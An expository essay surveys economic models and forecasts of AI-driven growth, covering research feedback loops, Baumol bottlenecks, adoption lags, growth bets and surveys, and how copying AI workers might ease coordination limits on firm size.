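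These results show that added research effort can overcome decades of accumulated difficulty, at least in a field where computers can check the answers, but not that l + f is above one. Proving theorems did little to create the AI systems that proved them, so the burst came mainly from a sudden rise in R. In the equation, such a rise speeds up discovery whatever the value of f, but the pace then falls as problems get harder unless R keeps rising.

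Mathematics may also be unusually well suited to parallel work. In the natural sciences, researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but the range of topics has narrowed by almost 5 percent, according to a study that Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) cite in *Bridging Distant Ideas*. Scientists with the same tools may converge on the same ideas, and thousands of copies of one model could converge even more, which would lower l. But AI can also open up neglected areas. After AlphaFold2 predicted protein structures, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown.

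### From AI research to the rest of the economy

A proof can be correct and important without raising anyone's output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. They expect the fastest progress where AI can easily check its own results, as in mathematics, software and games, and slower progress in messier fields. So AI research could accelerate for some time while economic growth barely changes.

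In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. These forecasts rest on few assumptions about future AI, but they suggest that even impressive gains in a few fields take time to show up in national accounts.

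The speed-up could spread if better AI also improved other kinds of research and paid for more chips. In Forethought's 2025 estimates, better software had about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration on its own. The figure was 65 percent for better chip designs and manufacturing methods, and 80 percent for producing more chips. The high returns to chip research help explain why a feedback loop through hardware looks stronger, although it is slower.

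*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these connections for the whole economy. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Strong returns in one sector can therefore make up for weak returns in another.

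In their simple simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and output still becomes infinite within six years. The tasks still left to humans don't prevent this if AI keeps taking them over quickly enough. The simulation shows that an economy could cross the threshold long before AI did most of the work. But Ord's point about rounds applies to the six-year figure, because some improvements take much longer than others. Developers can redesign the software around a model in seconds, while a better training method takes months and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

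## Tasks that stay slow and the pace of adoption

Even if AI took over most production and research, some work might still need people, and that work could eventually limit how fast the whole economy grows. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how this happens. A string quartet needs as many musicians and as much playing time as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces many times more. Musicians could take other jobs, so their pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere, and concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

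Most people want some of everything, so when refrigerators become cheaper, households spend the savings on other things, such as restaurant meals, medical care or schooling. Services that improve slowly therefore take up a growing share of spending. This shift, known as Baumol's effect, gives those services more weight in the economy's growth rate, which is the average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by spending.

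Suppose an economy spends half its income on goods whose productivity rises by 10 percent a year and half on services whose productivity rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, growth develops as follows:

| Year | Share of spending on goods | Growth of the whole economy (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 20 | 29% | 3.6 |
| 50 | 10% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.1 |

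The goods improve just as fast in year 100 as at the start, but by then they are so cheap that they hardly affect growth.

Computers have followed this pattern. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income paid to computers fell from 4.3 percent at the height of the dot-com boom to 3.0 percent recently. Computers became cheaper faster than firms found uses for more of them, as expected when the elasticity is below one.

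In a 2019 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones were the first to apply Baumol's effect to AI. They treated AI as the latest stage of automation. As each task is automated, existing machines are spread across more tasks and workers can concentrate on those that remain. They found that bottlenecks could hold growth down as long as some essential tasks needed people, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

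### The most that automation can add

The formula for an economy made of many tasks gives the possible rise in output when people still do some of those tasks. Suppose people do all the tasks at first and divide their time evenly among them. If L is the total amount of work and the total quantity of tasks is set to one, each task's output is L, and so is the economy's.

AI then takes over every task except a share h and makes their output unlimited. The formula raises each task's output to the power (σ−1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below one, this power is negative, so a task with unlimited output adds zero to the sum and only the human tasks still matter. All the workers move to those tasks, which raises the output of each to L/h. The formula becomes

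Y = (h × (L/h)^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)) = L × h^(−1/(1−σ)).

Output therefore rises by at most a factor of h^(−1/(1−σ)). If a tenth of tasks stay human (h = 0.1) and the elasticity σ is 0.5, output can rise at most a hundredfold. A factor of ten comes from the automated tasks no longer limiting output, and another from having ten times as many workers on each remaining task. If the displaced workers couldn't learn the remaining jobs, output would rise only tenfold. Tadepalli derives the same limit for AI research in which some tasks still need human researchers.

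The same gain can look like very different growth rates, depending on how long automation takes:

| Tasks that stay human | Elasticity | Largest possible gain | Growth if it takes 20 years (% a year) | Growth if it takes 100 years (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 4-fold | 7 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 100-fold | 26 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 10,000-fold | 58 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 2.4-fold | 4 | 0.9 |
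| 10% | 0.2 | 18-fold | 15 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 316-fold | 33 | 5.9 |

If a tenth of tasks were left to people and the elasticity were 0.5, a 20-year transition would bring growth close to the explosive threshold. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at their remaining tasks. Bottlenecks therefore rule out endless growth from automation alone, but a generation of extremely fast growth remains possible.

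The limit assumes that everything except human work becomes unlimited, including factories and power stations. If only thinking becomes unlimited, the gain is much smaller. Suppose labour earns 60 percent of income and cognitive jobs make up 62 percent of employment, roughly the American figures. Suppose also that AI takes over all cognitive work, the people who did it move to other jobs, and the stock of ordinary machines stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, output only about doubles.

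The elasticity is uncertain. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti used 0.5, a typical estimate for substitution between capital and labour, and argued that the right value for tasks was probably that or lower. Their later work uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that criticises their forecasts. Charles Jones calculated that replacing all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. The task model gives that figure with an elasticity of 0.2 if the displaced workers don't move to other tasks. With 0.5, GDP would double. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, note that some estimates are above one, in which case the gain in GDP would have no limit.

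### What past automation predicts

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure the past pace of automation. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least a hundred essential tasks that people had once done by hand in each of several American industries, and to estimate in which years machines did them. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over roughly 2 percent of the tasks people still did, and about 4 percent in computers and electronics.

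Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official productivity data and found that machines improved at their tasks at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation therefore comes after a task is automated, because machines then improve at it faster than workers would have. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, almost all later productivity growth would have been lost, even with existing machines improving as fast as they did. In the March version of the paper, they lower the gap to at least 3 points and put the lost growth at 87 percent.

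ChatGPT's judgment is a shaky basis for such precise figures, and in the January version Jones and Tonetti call it the key "weak link" in their results. When they halved the estimated pace of automation, the share of growth lost fell to 45 percent, so automation still explained much of past growth, but far from all of it.

They then projected the model forward. Automation raises output, higher output funds more research, and research allows further automation. In the January version, annual growth in output per person starts at 1.4 percent and rises very slowly. By 2040 output per person is only 4 percent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate, and by 2060 it is 19 percent higher.

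The model has three versions. In the first, machines eventually take over every task and growth explodes. In the second, 3 percent of tasks stay human forever, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. In the third, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and growth still explodes. The three paths are almost identical for the first 75 years, so whether a few tasks are impossible to automate hardly affects growth this century. Growth over that period depends heavily on how quickly machines take over the other tasks.

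Even a self-reinforcing process can take a long time to speed up. Jones and Tonetti illustrate this with a simplified equation in which the strength of the feedback is 1.4, well above the value of one at which growth starts to accelerate. The time until output becomes infinite is

1 / ((1.4 − 1) × initial growth rate).

That is 178 years starting from 1.4 percent growth, or 50 years if an earlier jump had already raised growth to 5 percent.

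The forecast is also sensitive to modest changes. If AI gave research productivity a one-time, permanent boost of 25 percent, output per person after 20 years would be 22 percent above the constant-growth path instead of 4 percent. According to Bayesian Investor, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the March version's faster projection, where the whole economy automates like the computer industry.

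### Whether that pace fits AI in 2026

Jones and Tonetti's historical data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could carry out long tasks unaided. At 2 percent a year, machines would need about 35 years to take over half of the tasks still left to people. By contrast, the length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete, which Tadepalli uses to track capability, has doubled every four to seven months. Doubling that length does not necessarily halve the work left to people. Software is also an extreme case, since nearly all of it happens on computers. Still, progress this fast makes history an unreliable guide to what AI will be able to do.

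Actual use of AI has grown much more slowly. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected about 14 percent of the tasks Americans do at work, and that people used it about a tenth of the times those tasks came up. That makes about 1.4 percent of all work, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. The measures aren't strictly comparable, but this is slower than the historical rate of 2 percent a year. So far, then, Jones and Tonetti's pace does not look too slow to describe AI's effect on production, though it may well be too slow to describe the growth of its abilities.

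In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks, where a breakthrough would be most valuable. The model also has no category for AI workers whose numbers grow with investment. Coey concedes that suggesting such additions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

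The model's assumption about when firms automate may matter as much. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms automate a task at the moment a machine costs exactly as much as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. This is reasonable for tractors, which gradually became better than horses and farmhands, but an AI system that could suddenly do a week's legal research for a few dollars would save firms a lot of money immediately.

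Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because of a forecast that general-purpose robots will match a typical human around 2030. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity would then no longer matter, because people would not be the bottleneck. It would still matter for whatever input was scarce, but an input that investment can expand holds growth back much less than a fixed number of people does. The 2030 date is harder to defend, because it rests on demonstrations of dexterous robots and a judgment that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering.

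### Why firms adopt slowly

Decades can pass between the arrival of a technology and its effect on measured productivity. Economists interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute cited electricity, cars and personal computers as examples, as reported in EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Electric motors brought large gains only after factories changed their layout to suit them.

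AI may be at a similar stage. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used central bank surveys to ask 6,000 executives about AI. About 70 percent of their firms used it, but the executives themselves averaged only an hour and a half of use a week, according to Markus' Academy (2026), a Princeton seminar series. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. In Fortune (2026) he estimated that American productivity rose by 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He suggested that firms were starting to benefit from earlier investment, but said that several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm a trend. Federal Reserve staff have since attributed most of the recent improvement to causes that predate generative AI.

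Unlike earlier technologies, a capable AI agent could help with its own adoption. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent could rewrite a company's software, retrain its staff and plan the new way of working. A new firm could also start with AI workers and have nothing to reorganise. The adoption lags of earlier technologies are therefore probably an upper estimate for AI that can do most jobs, though they may be a good guide for AI that does only parts of jobs.

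### Moll and Imas's case against double-digit growth

Forecasts from people at AI companies are often far above any growth rate in the economic record. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that growth could reach 30 percent or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for the economy to double during the 2030s, possibly more than once. At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add a total of 0.5 percent to output over ten years.

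In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are already exploding but think this is very unlikely to push growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, but stress that this is not a forecast.

They recommend considering income levels before growth rates. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years is predicting growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a good check on casual forecasts, but it can't show that rapid growth is impossible. In the example where a tenth of tasks are left to people, the hundredfold gain looks just as incredible, yet it follows from a model with severe bottlenecks.

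Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory permits an explosion. They argue that the models producing one depend on five assumptions, all of which would have to hold:

- **Automation:** AI quickly takes over work throughout the economy.
- **Spending:** People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, rather than on goods that still need people or scarce materials. This is Baumol's effect.
- **Demand and investment:** Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
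- **Security:** AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- **Research:** AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

The five assumptions behind fast growth are not independent, so fast growth is less improbable than it may sound. AI that could do nearly all jobs could also do most research, so if the first assumption held, the last would probably hold too. A short period of double-digit growth may not need all five. In Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis, cheap AI workers produce 30 percent growth without any technological progress.

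Growth models give the assumption about security less attention than it deserves. Jones points out that bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI but could bring its dangers forward. If production needs every link in a chain, an attacker can stop it by breaking just one.

### Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues' working paper offers a way to test how much would have to change for growth to reach double digits. It follows the American economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions and gives no probabilities for them:

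| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | – | 35% | 57% | over 100% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth (% a year) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Charles Jones worked on both this paper and the one with Tonetti. The January version of the earlier model used the same elasticity, 0.5, but put output per person only 4 percent above trend by 2040. The extreme scenario puts GDP 32 percent above trend by 2030, mainly because AI's share of work rises more than twentyfold in three and a half years and AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it does. The two papers therefore differ over how fast AI spreads and how much it saves on each task more than over whether bottlenecks exist.

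In Korinek and colleagues' model, faster research raises labour productivity by less than 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. This is partly because physical tasks slow research down and partly because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Growth can therefore exceed 15 percent without Moll and Imas's assumption about research, at least for a year or so. The model also excludes rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues don't extend it beyond 2030. So it doesn't show whether 15 percent growth would last.

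Baumol's effect is visible in wages. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5 percent lower than it would be without AI, while pay in other jobs, such as construction and care, is 34 percent higher. Total labour income is almost unchanged, so nearly all the income from the extra output goes to owners of capital. Moll and Imas's assumption about demand depends on whether those owners would spend or invest all of it. The model cannot be used to test this, since it has no mechanism by which layoffs could reduce spending and cause further layoffs.

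Growth would also depend on how quickly firms could add capital. GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent above the no-AI path if the supply of capital responded only weakly to higher returns, and 43 percent above it if the supply were unlimited at today's return.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do, and ran the answers through the model. The median result was GDP growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists about growth directly, their median forecast was lower, at 3.5 percent, even in its scenario of highly capable AI and robots. However, the public was estimating AI's abilities rather than forecasting growth, and many respondents may not have thought about what their answers implied for the economy.

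### Bets and surveys

Moll has bet on his view, on terms described in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession does not count.

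At those odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if the chance of such a year is 20 percent. That number is only a rough guide to what the bettors believe, because an extra dollar would probably matter less to the fast-growth side if the economy had just grown by 15 percent, so they might want a higher probability before accepting the bet. A report from November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), gives different stakes at the same odds and names Robin Hanson among those betting against fast growth. In Hanson's model of machine intelligence, output grows by 45 percent a year once machines are cheap enough to replace workers, so his objection may be to the bet's date.

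Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier bet with a higher threshold and a later deadline. Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if, before 2043, gross world product or world energy consumption rises more than 30 percent above its previous yearly peak within one year.

About 80 percent of each group the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like the world of 2026. But the question was about how the world would look, and that answer would fit the modest scenario and perhaps the substantial one. The institute's analysts said growth might stay modest because of slow adoption, limited supplies of energy and chips, trade conflict and ageing populations. The economist Gad Levanon expects American growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, which is above most current projections.

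### What GDP leaves out

AI could also improve people's lives without raising measured growth much. Someone who asks a chatbot to prepare a tax return instead of paying an accountant gets the same service, but GDP falls by the accountant's fee. Korinek and colleagues leave the use of AI at home out of their model for this reason. Better health is another gain that GDP mostly doesn't measure. Charles Jones suggests that AI-based research could add years of healthy life, and according to the blog Conversable Economist, such benefits could matter more to people than faster growth.

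The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that, for now, GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution because it counts the huge sums that companies spend on data centres. It can also understate AI's wider effects on productivity, because companies often record the cost of training models and improving data as a running expense, even though the results, like a new machine, may be useful for years.

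A deeper problem is that GDP weights each product by its price. The computer on an office desk has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth stayed close to 2 percent. This weighting is reasonable, because a further doubling of something very cheap usually adds little to people's lives, but it makes GDP a poor measure of what a machine society could physically do. Such a society could expand its computing, industry or military power enormously while its GDP grew only moderately. Barnett and Sanders's bet partly avoids the problem by including energy use.

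### When the buyers are machines

Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for decades: comforting an elderly patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. These tasks are bottlenecks for different reasons, and a machine society would face only some of these bottlenecks.

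AI agents don't grow old or need kindergartens, so care and teaching are bottlenecks only as long as people buy them. Some services would stay human even if robots could provide them well, because many customers want a human carer, teacher or footballer. Moll and Imas call these relational goods. A data centre, by contrast, needs wiring whoever owns it, and people will do that work only until a robot can. Negotiation falls in between, since it is hard partly because human partners want to deal with someone they trust.

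If people own the machines and spend most of their income, human services could dominate the economy, as Baumol's effect predicts. People also tend to work fewer hours as they get richer, which would make those services scarcer. The effect is weaker if owners reinvest heavily. Suppose they spend half of all income on human services that grow by 1 percent a year and invest the other half in machine production that grows by 30 percent. Total output then grows by about 15 percent a year. That rate would not fall as long as owners kept investing half their income, because the share going to machines would depend on how much they saved, not on the price of human services. AI agents that owned capital might spend nothing on human services.

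Machine buyers would still face their own bottlenecks, such as electricity, chip factories and experiments that take a fixed time. Baumol's effect would apply to these too. More and more spending would go to whichever essential input grew most slowly, and economic growth would move towards that input's growth rate. If electricity supply could grow by 10 percent a year and the economy could not use it more efficiently, output would eventually grow at about 10 percent, which is 20 times the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their tasks.

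A single firm can avoid many bottlenecks that slow a whole economy. Nvidia designs chips and does not run hospitals or schools, so slow productivity growth in those services hardly limits its sales. A firm that automated all its work could therefore grow very fast long before the wider economy did, until it ran short of customers or of supplies that other firms still produced slowly.

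## Coordination inside large organisations

A firm that automated all its work would still have to organise it. Economists have mostly used coordination costs, the losses that come with size, to explain why firms do not grow without limit.

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why one big firm does not produce everything. He argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out what suppliers charge and agree a contract for each purchase, whereas an employer signs one contract with a worker, who then follows instructions within agreed limits. But organising work inside a firm has costs too. As a firm takes on more activities, its managers find each extra one harder to organise and make worse use of people and equipment. The firm may also have to pay more to attract staff who would prefer to work for a smaller one. A firm therefore expands until organising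 one more transaction internally costs as much as using the market or leaving the work to another firm.

This rule makes AI's effect on the size of firms hard to predict, because a technology can lower both the cost of organising work inside a firm and the cost of using markets. Coase's example was the telephone, which helps a manager run a distant branch but also helps a buyer deal with distant suppliers. Firms get smaller if a technology cuts the cost of using markets by more than the cost of organising. AI agents that could manage workers could also compare suppliers, negotiate contracts and check deliveries, so firms might shrink even as they became easier to run.

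### The time it takes to absorb managers

Edith Penrose's book *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) is about how fast a firm can grow, rather than how large it can become. Expansion needs managers who know the firm and are used to working together. Managers hired from outside need experience in the firm before they are much use, and training them takes existing managers away from other work.

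Suppose each experienced manager can train one newcomer to the same standard every five years. The management team then doubles every five years, or grows by about 15 percent a year. A firm that expanded much faster would have to rely on managers who did not yet know the business. But a firm could keep growing at 15 percent a year however large it became, so Penrose's argument about training managers doesn't explain why the largest firms grow more slowly than medium-sized ones.

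### Orders that lose accuracy

The economist Oliver Williamson offered an explanation that does depend on size. In his 1967 model, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) set out and extend in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, a firm's control over its workers weakens with every layer of management:

A = a^(n−1)

Here a is the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out, n is the number of levels, and A is the share that survives from top to bottom. A firm with n levels has n − 1 hand-offs. If 90 percent of intentions survive each hand-off, 59 percent survive five and 35 percent survive ten.

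Part of the loss comes from garbled messages. Williamson cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people redraw a picture in turn, each copying the previous person's version. After eighteen copies, an owl had become a recognisable cat. The rest of the loss comes from limited attention. A chief executive who is already fully occupied can learn about a new division only by knowing less about the old ones. Williamson stressed that control weakens even when everyone wants the same thing.

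The losses build up slowly, because each extra layer greatly increases the number of workers a firm can manage. The table assumes ten subordinates per manager:

| Workers at the bottom | Hand-offs | Intent surviving at 90% each | Intent surviving at 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 66% | 96% |
| 1 million | 6 | 53% | 94% |
| 10 billion | 10 | 35% | 90% |

In Williamson's model, output per worker falls in proportion to the surviving intent, so a firm with a million workers gets about a third less from each of them than a firm with a hundred. This is a serious disadvantage against smaller competitors, but large savings in production could outweigh it. If machines raised accuracy from 90 to 99 percent, the million-worker firm would produce 77 percent more. The firm could make that improvement only once, so it would raise the level of output but not the long-run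 growth rate.

Economists disagree about whether such losses have to limit size. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that they don't have to if employees can't tell when their work is being checked. Marris and Mueller (1980) built a model in which monitoring corrects errors and an organisation can grow forever without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both arguments. In their own simulation, every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if its environment stays the same. They object to Marris and Mueller that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original. This is true, but a firm can send the original instructions to everyone instead of passing copies down a chain, provided people have time to read them.

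### Scarce experts

In Luis Garicano's 2000 model, teaching every worker everything costs a firm too much, so ordinary workers deal with common problems and pass unusual ones up to experts. The experts' time then limits how many workers the firm can support.

Suppose each worker meets ten problems a week, solves nine and passes one on to an expert, who spends two hours on it. In a 40-hour week, one expert can support 20 workers. If better training halved the number of problems that workers passed on, the same expert could support 40. Better communication would also help by reducing the time each problem takes. But growth adds new kinds of problems, and a firm that enters an unfamiliar business may need its experts for nearly everything at first.

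### Tests on real firms

*Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?* (Canbäck, Samouel and Price, 2006) tests a later version of Williamson's theory on 784 large American manufacturers. In that version, size causes four problems: employees lose sight of what their work is for, entrenched managers lose touch with reality, pay rewards seniority instead of merit, and information gets distorted between layers of the hierarchy.

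Entrenched management had the clearest effect on growth. A firm one standard deviation worse on this measure grew 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations more slowly. Weak incentives reduced profits. Distorted communication, which is central to Williamson's 1967 model, had no clear effect on growth or profits. Large firms gained from spreading their fixed costs over more output, which helps explain why size and performance show no strong direct relationship.

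The result on entrenched management may partly be an effect of company age. Canbäck and colleagues measured entrenchment by how long leaders had been in place and how old the company was, and Loderer and Waelchli found that older firms grow more slowly even when size is held fixed.

William Ouchi's *Transmission Control through Organizational Hierarchy* (1978) tested control loss more directly, using 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments. Control over results passed through three levels of hierarchy with little loss, but control over behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depended on local conditions. Some of the lost control in Williamson's model may therefore be sensible adaptation. For example, a head office can pass a sales target down several layers intact without necessarily wanting every branch to pursue it in the same way.

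These studies provide stronger evidence of harm from poor incentives and entrenched managers than of harm from garbled messages. A firm staffed by AI copies with the same aims might avoid the incentive problems altogether.

### What copying could remove

The theories overlap, but the costs they describe have four main sources:

| Source | In a human firm | Could copying remove it? |
|---|---|---|
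| Conflicting aims | Supervision, bonuses, office politics, hidden information | Mostly, if the copies share the owner's aims |
| Slow communication | Meetings, reports, layers of management | Partly, since messages travel faster but still take work to absorb |
| Training people | Years before a new manager or expert is fully useful | Almost entirely |
| Difficulty of the problem | Plans with many connected parts, steps that must happen in order | No |

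Removing the need to train staff would raise a firm's growth rate more than removing conflict or slow communication, because training limits how fast a firm can add staff, while the other two mainly reduce what it gets from the staff it has. A firm that could copy its managers would escape Penrose's limit, and its growth would depend on how quickly it could buy chips and find customers. It could also copy Garicano's experts whenever workers had more unusual problems than the existing experts could handle.

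In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) focuses on the coordination costs that arise from people's conflicting aims. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. In many industries, large producers have an advantage because they can spread fixed costs, but coordination costs rise faster than the number of people, so companies stop growing. If every worker were an AGI that wanted what the chief executive wanted, the firm could do without most auditing and supervision, and its staff would have no reason to hide information from one another.

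Dai adds that a merger between monopolies could make prices more efficient. Suppose an engine costs $100 to make and a monopoly sells it to a carmaker for $150. The carmaker turns down some sales that would be profitable at the true cost of $100. A firm that owned both businesses could base its decisions on the true cost. Companies can already merge for this reason, but the merged company is harder to manage. Without that drawback, Dai sees no efficiency reason against having copies of one AGI run the whole economy.

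The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned this in the comments. In his experience of large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan was too large and complicated to understand easily, not that he disagreed with its aims. Explaining the whole plan to every worker might be too expensive even if they all agreed. Wei Dai replied that a firm could let each division run like a separate company while a chief executive looked for rare opportunities to coordinate them, which would make the firm at least as efficient as its parts.

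Shah came to accept that conflicting aims probably do more harm than the other problems, which fits the evidence from manufacturers. Dai was still somewhat uncertain, partly because Robin Hanson had told him that "perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Hanson did not say what the other obstacles were, but an obvious candidate is the difficulty of coordination itself, because two identical agents can still book the same machine for the same hour.

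### Superorganisms and automated firms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers how copied workers could stay loyal. The workers are emulations, software models of particular human brains. A "superorganism" is a group of related emulations whose members are willing to be deleted for the group's shared aims.

Such a group could save a worker's state at peak concentration. Whenever a short job came up, the group would start a copy from that state and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might raise productivity several-fold for tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the one that learned best and use it as the starting point for the next round. To keep everyone's aims the same, it would test the saved version thoroughly and delete each copy before experience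 could change its values.

Deleting a copy is a problem for long projects because it removes what the copy has learned along with any change in its values. Shulman suggests saving a new version once a worker has picked up the necessary information. The group would have to test that version again, since its values would have had more time to change. Dai expects AGIs to have an advantage over emulations, because emulations suited to different jobs would come from different people with different values, whereas copies of one AGI could specialise and probably keep the same aims.

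The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies similar ideas to a whole company in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Erdil and Besiroglu. He imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies could review every piece of code and handle every negotiation according to one plan. A company could also copy an entire team that works well together. Patel puts the chance that this picture is roughly right at only 25 percent.

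Patel's point about stored knowledge weakens Garicano's reason for having a hierarchy. Even a small language model contains more knowledge of both physics and plumbing than any non-expert has, because facts take up little of its capacity. Firms could therefore give every AI worker much of the knowledge that only specialists have today. Patel still expects specialisation in complex skills, which take up more capacity. A firm could also buy more of its chief executive's attention by paying for more computing. He suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for its central AI, because one good strategic decision could be worth billions.

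The hardest part of Patel's plan is merging what the copies learn. He suggests written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations, or edits to the central model itself. Written summaries already work, but they leave things out, so they bring back some of the loss Williamson described. The other methods might avoid this loss, and the case for a company of Google's size acting as a single mind depends heavily on them.

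### Local knowledge

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason for leaving decisions to people on the spot. He argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which customers are loyal, and a shipper knows which lorry is half empty. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words, and it may be out of date by the time it reaches a planner.

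Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens both parts of this argument. It can turn local know-how into data that a headquarters can store and copy, and it can process far more of that data than any human manager. They model a headquarters with N branches, of which it can process information from only K. Central ownership produces more than local ownership if

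λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

Here λ measures the benefit of coordination, as the number of times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters runs the branches together. The share of that effort's value that the manager could still produce without headquarters is α. Suppose there are 100 branches and α is one half. If headquarters can follow only ten branches, the condition holds only when coordination makes effort at least 15 times as valuable. If it can follow all 100, a factor of about 1.5 is enough. (Central ownership may also do better in some cases below these thresholds.)

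Retailers used computers to centralise decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to set when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to its headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales fell from about half to a third. These examples show that better information can shift decisions to headquarters and help large chains spread, but not that larger chains grow faster. Baking times are also much easier to plan than new products.

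Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why some decisions would stay local. Rare situations leave little data to learn from, and in some markets a delay of milliseconds is too long. Local managers may also do better in turbulent periods, and explosive growth would bring one of the most turbulent in economic history.

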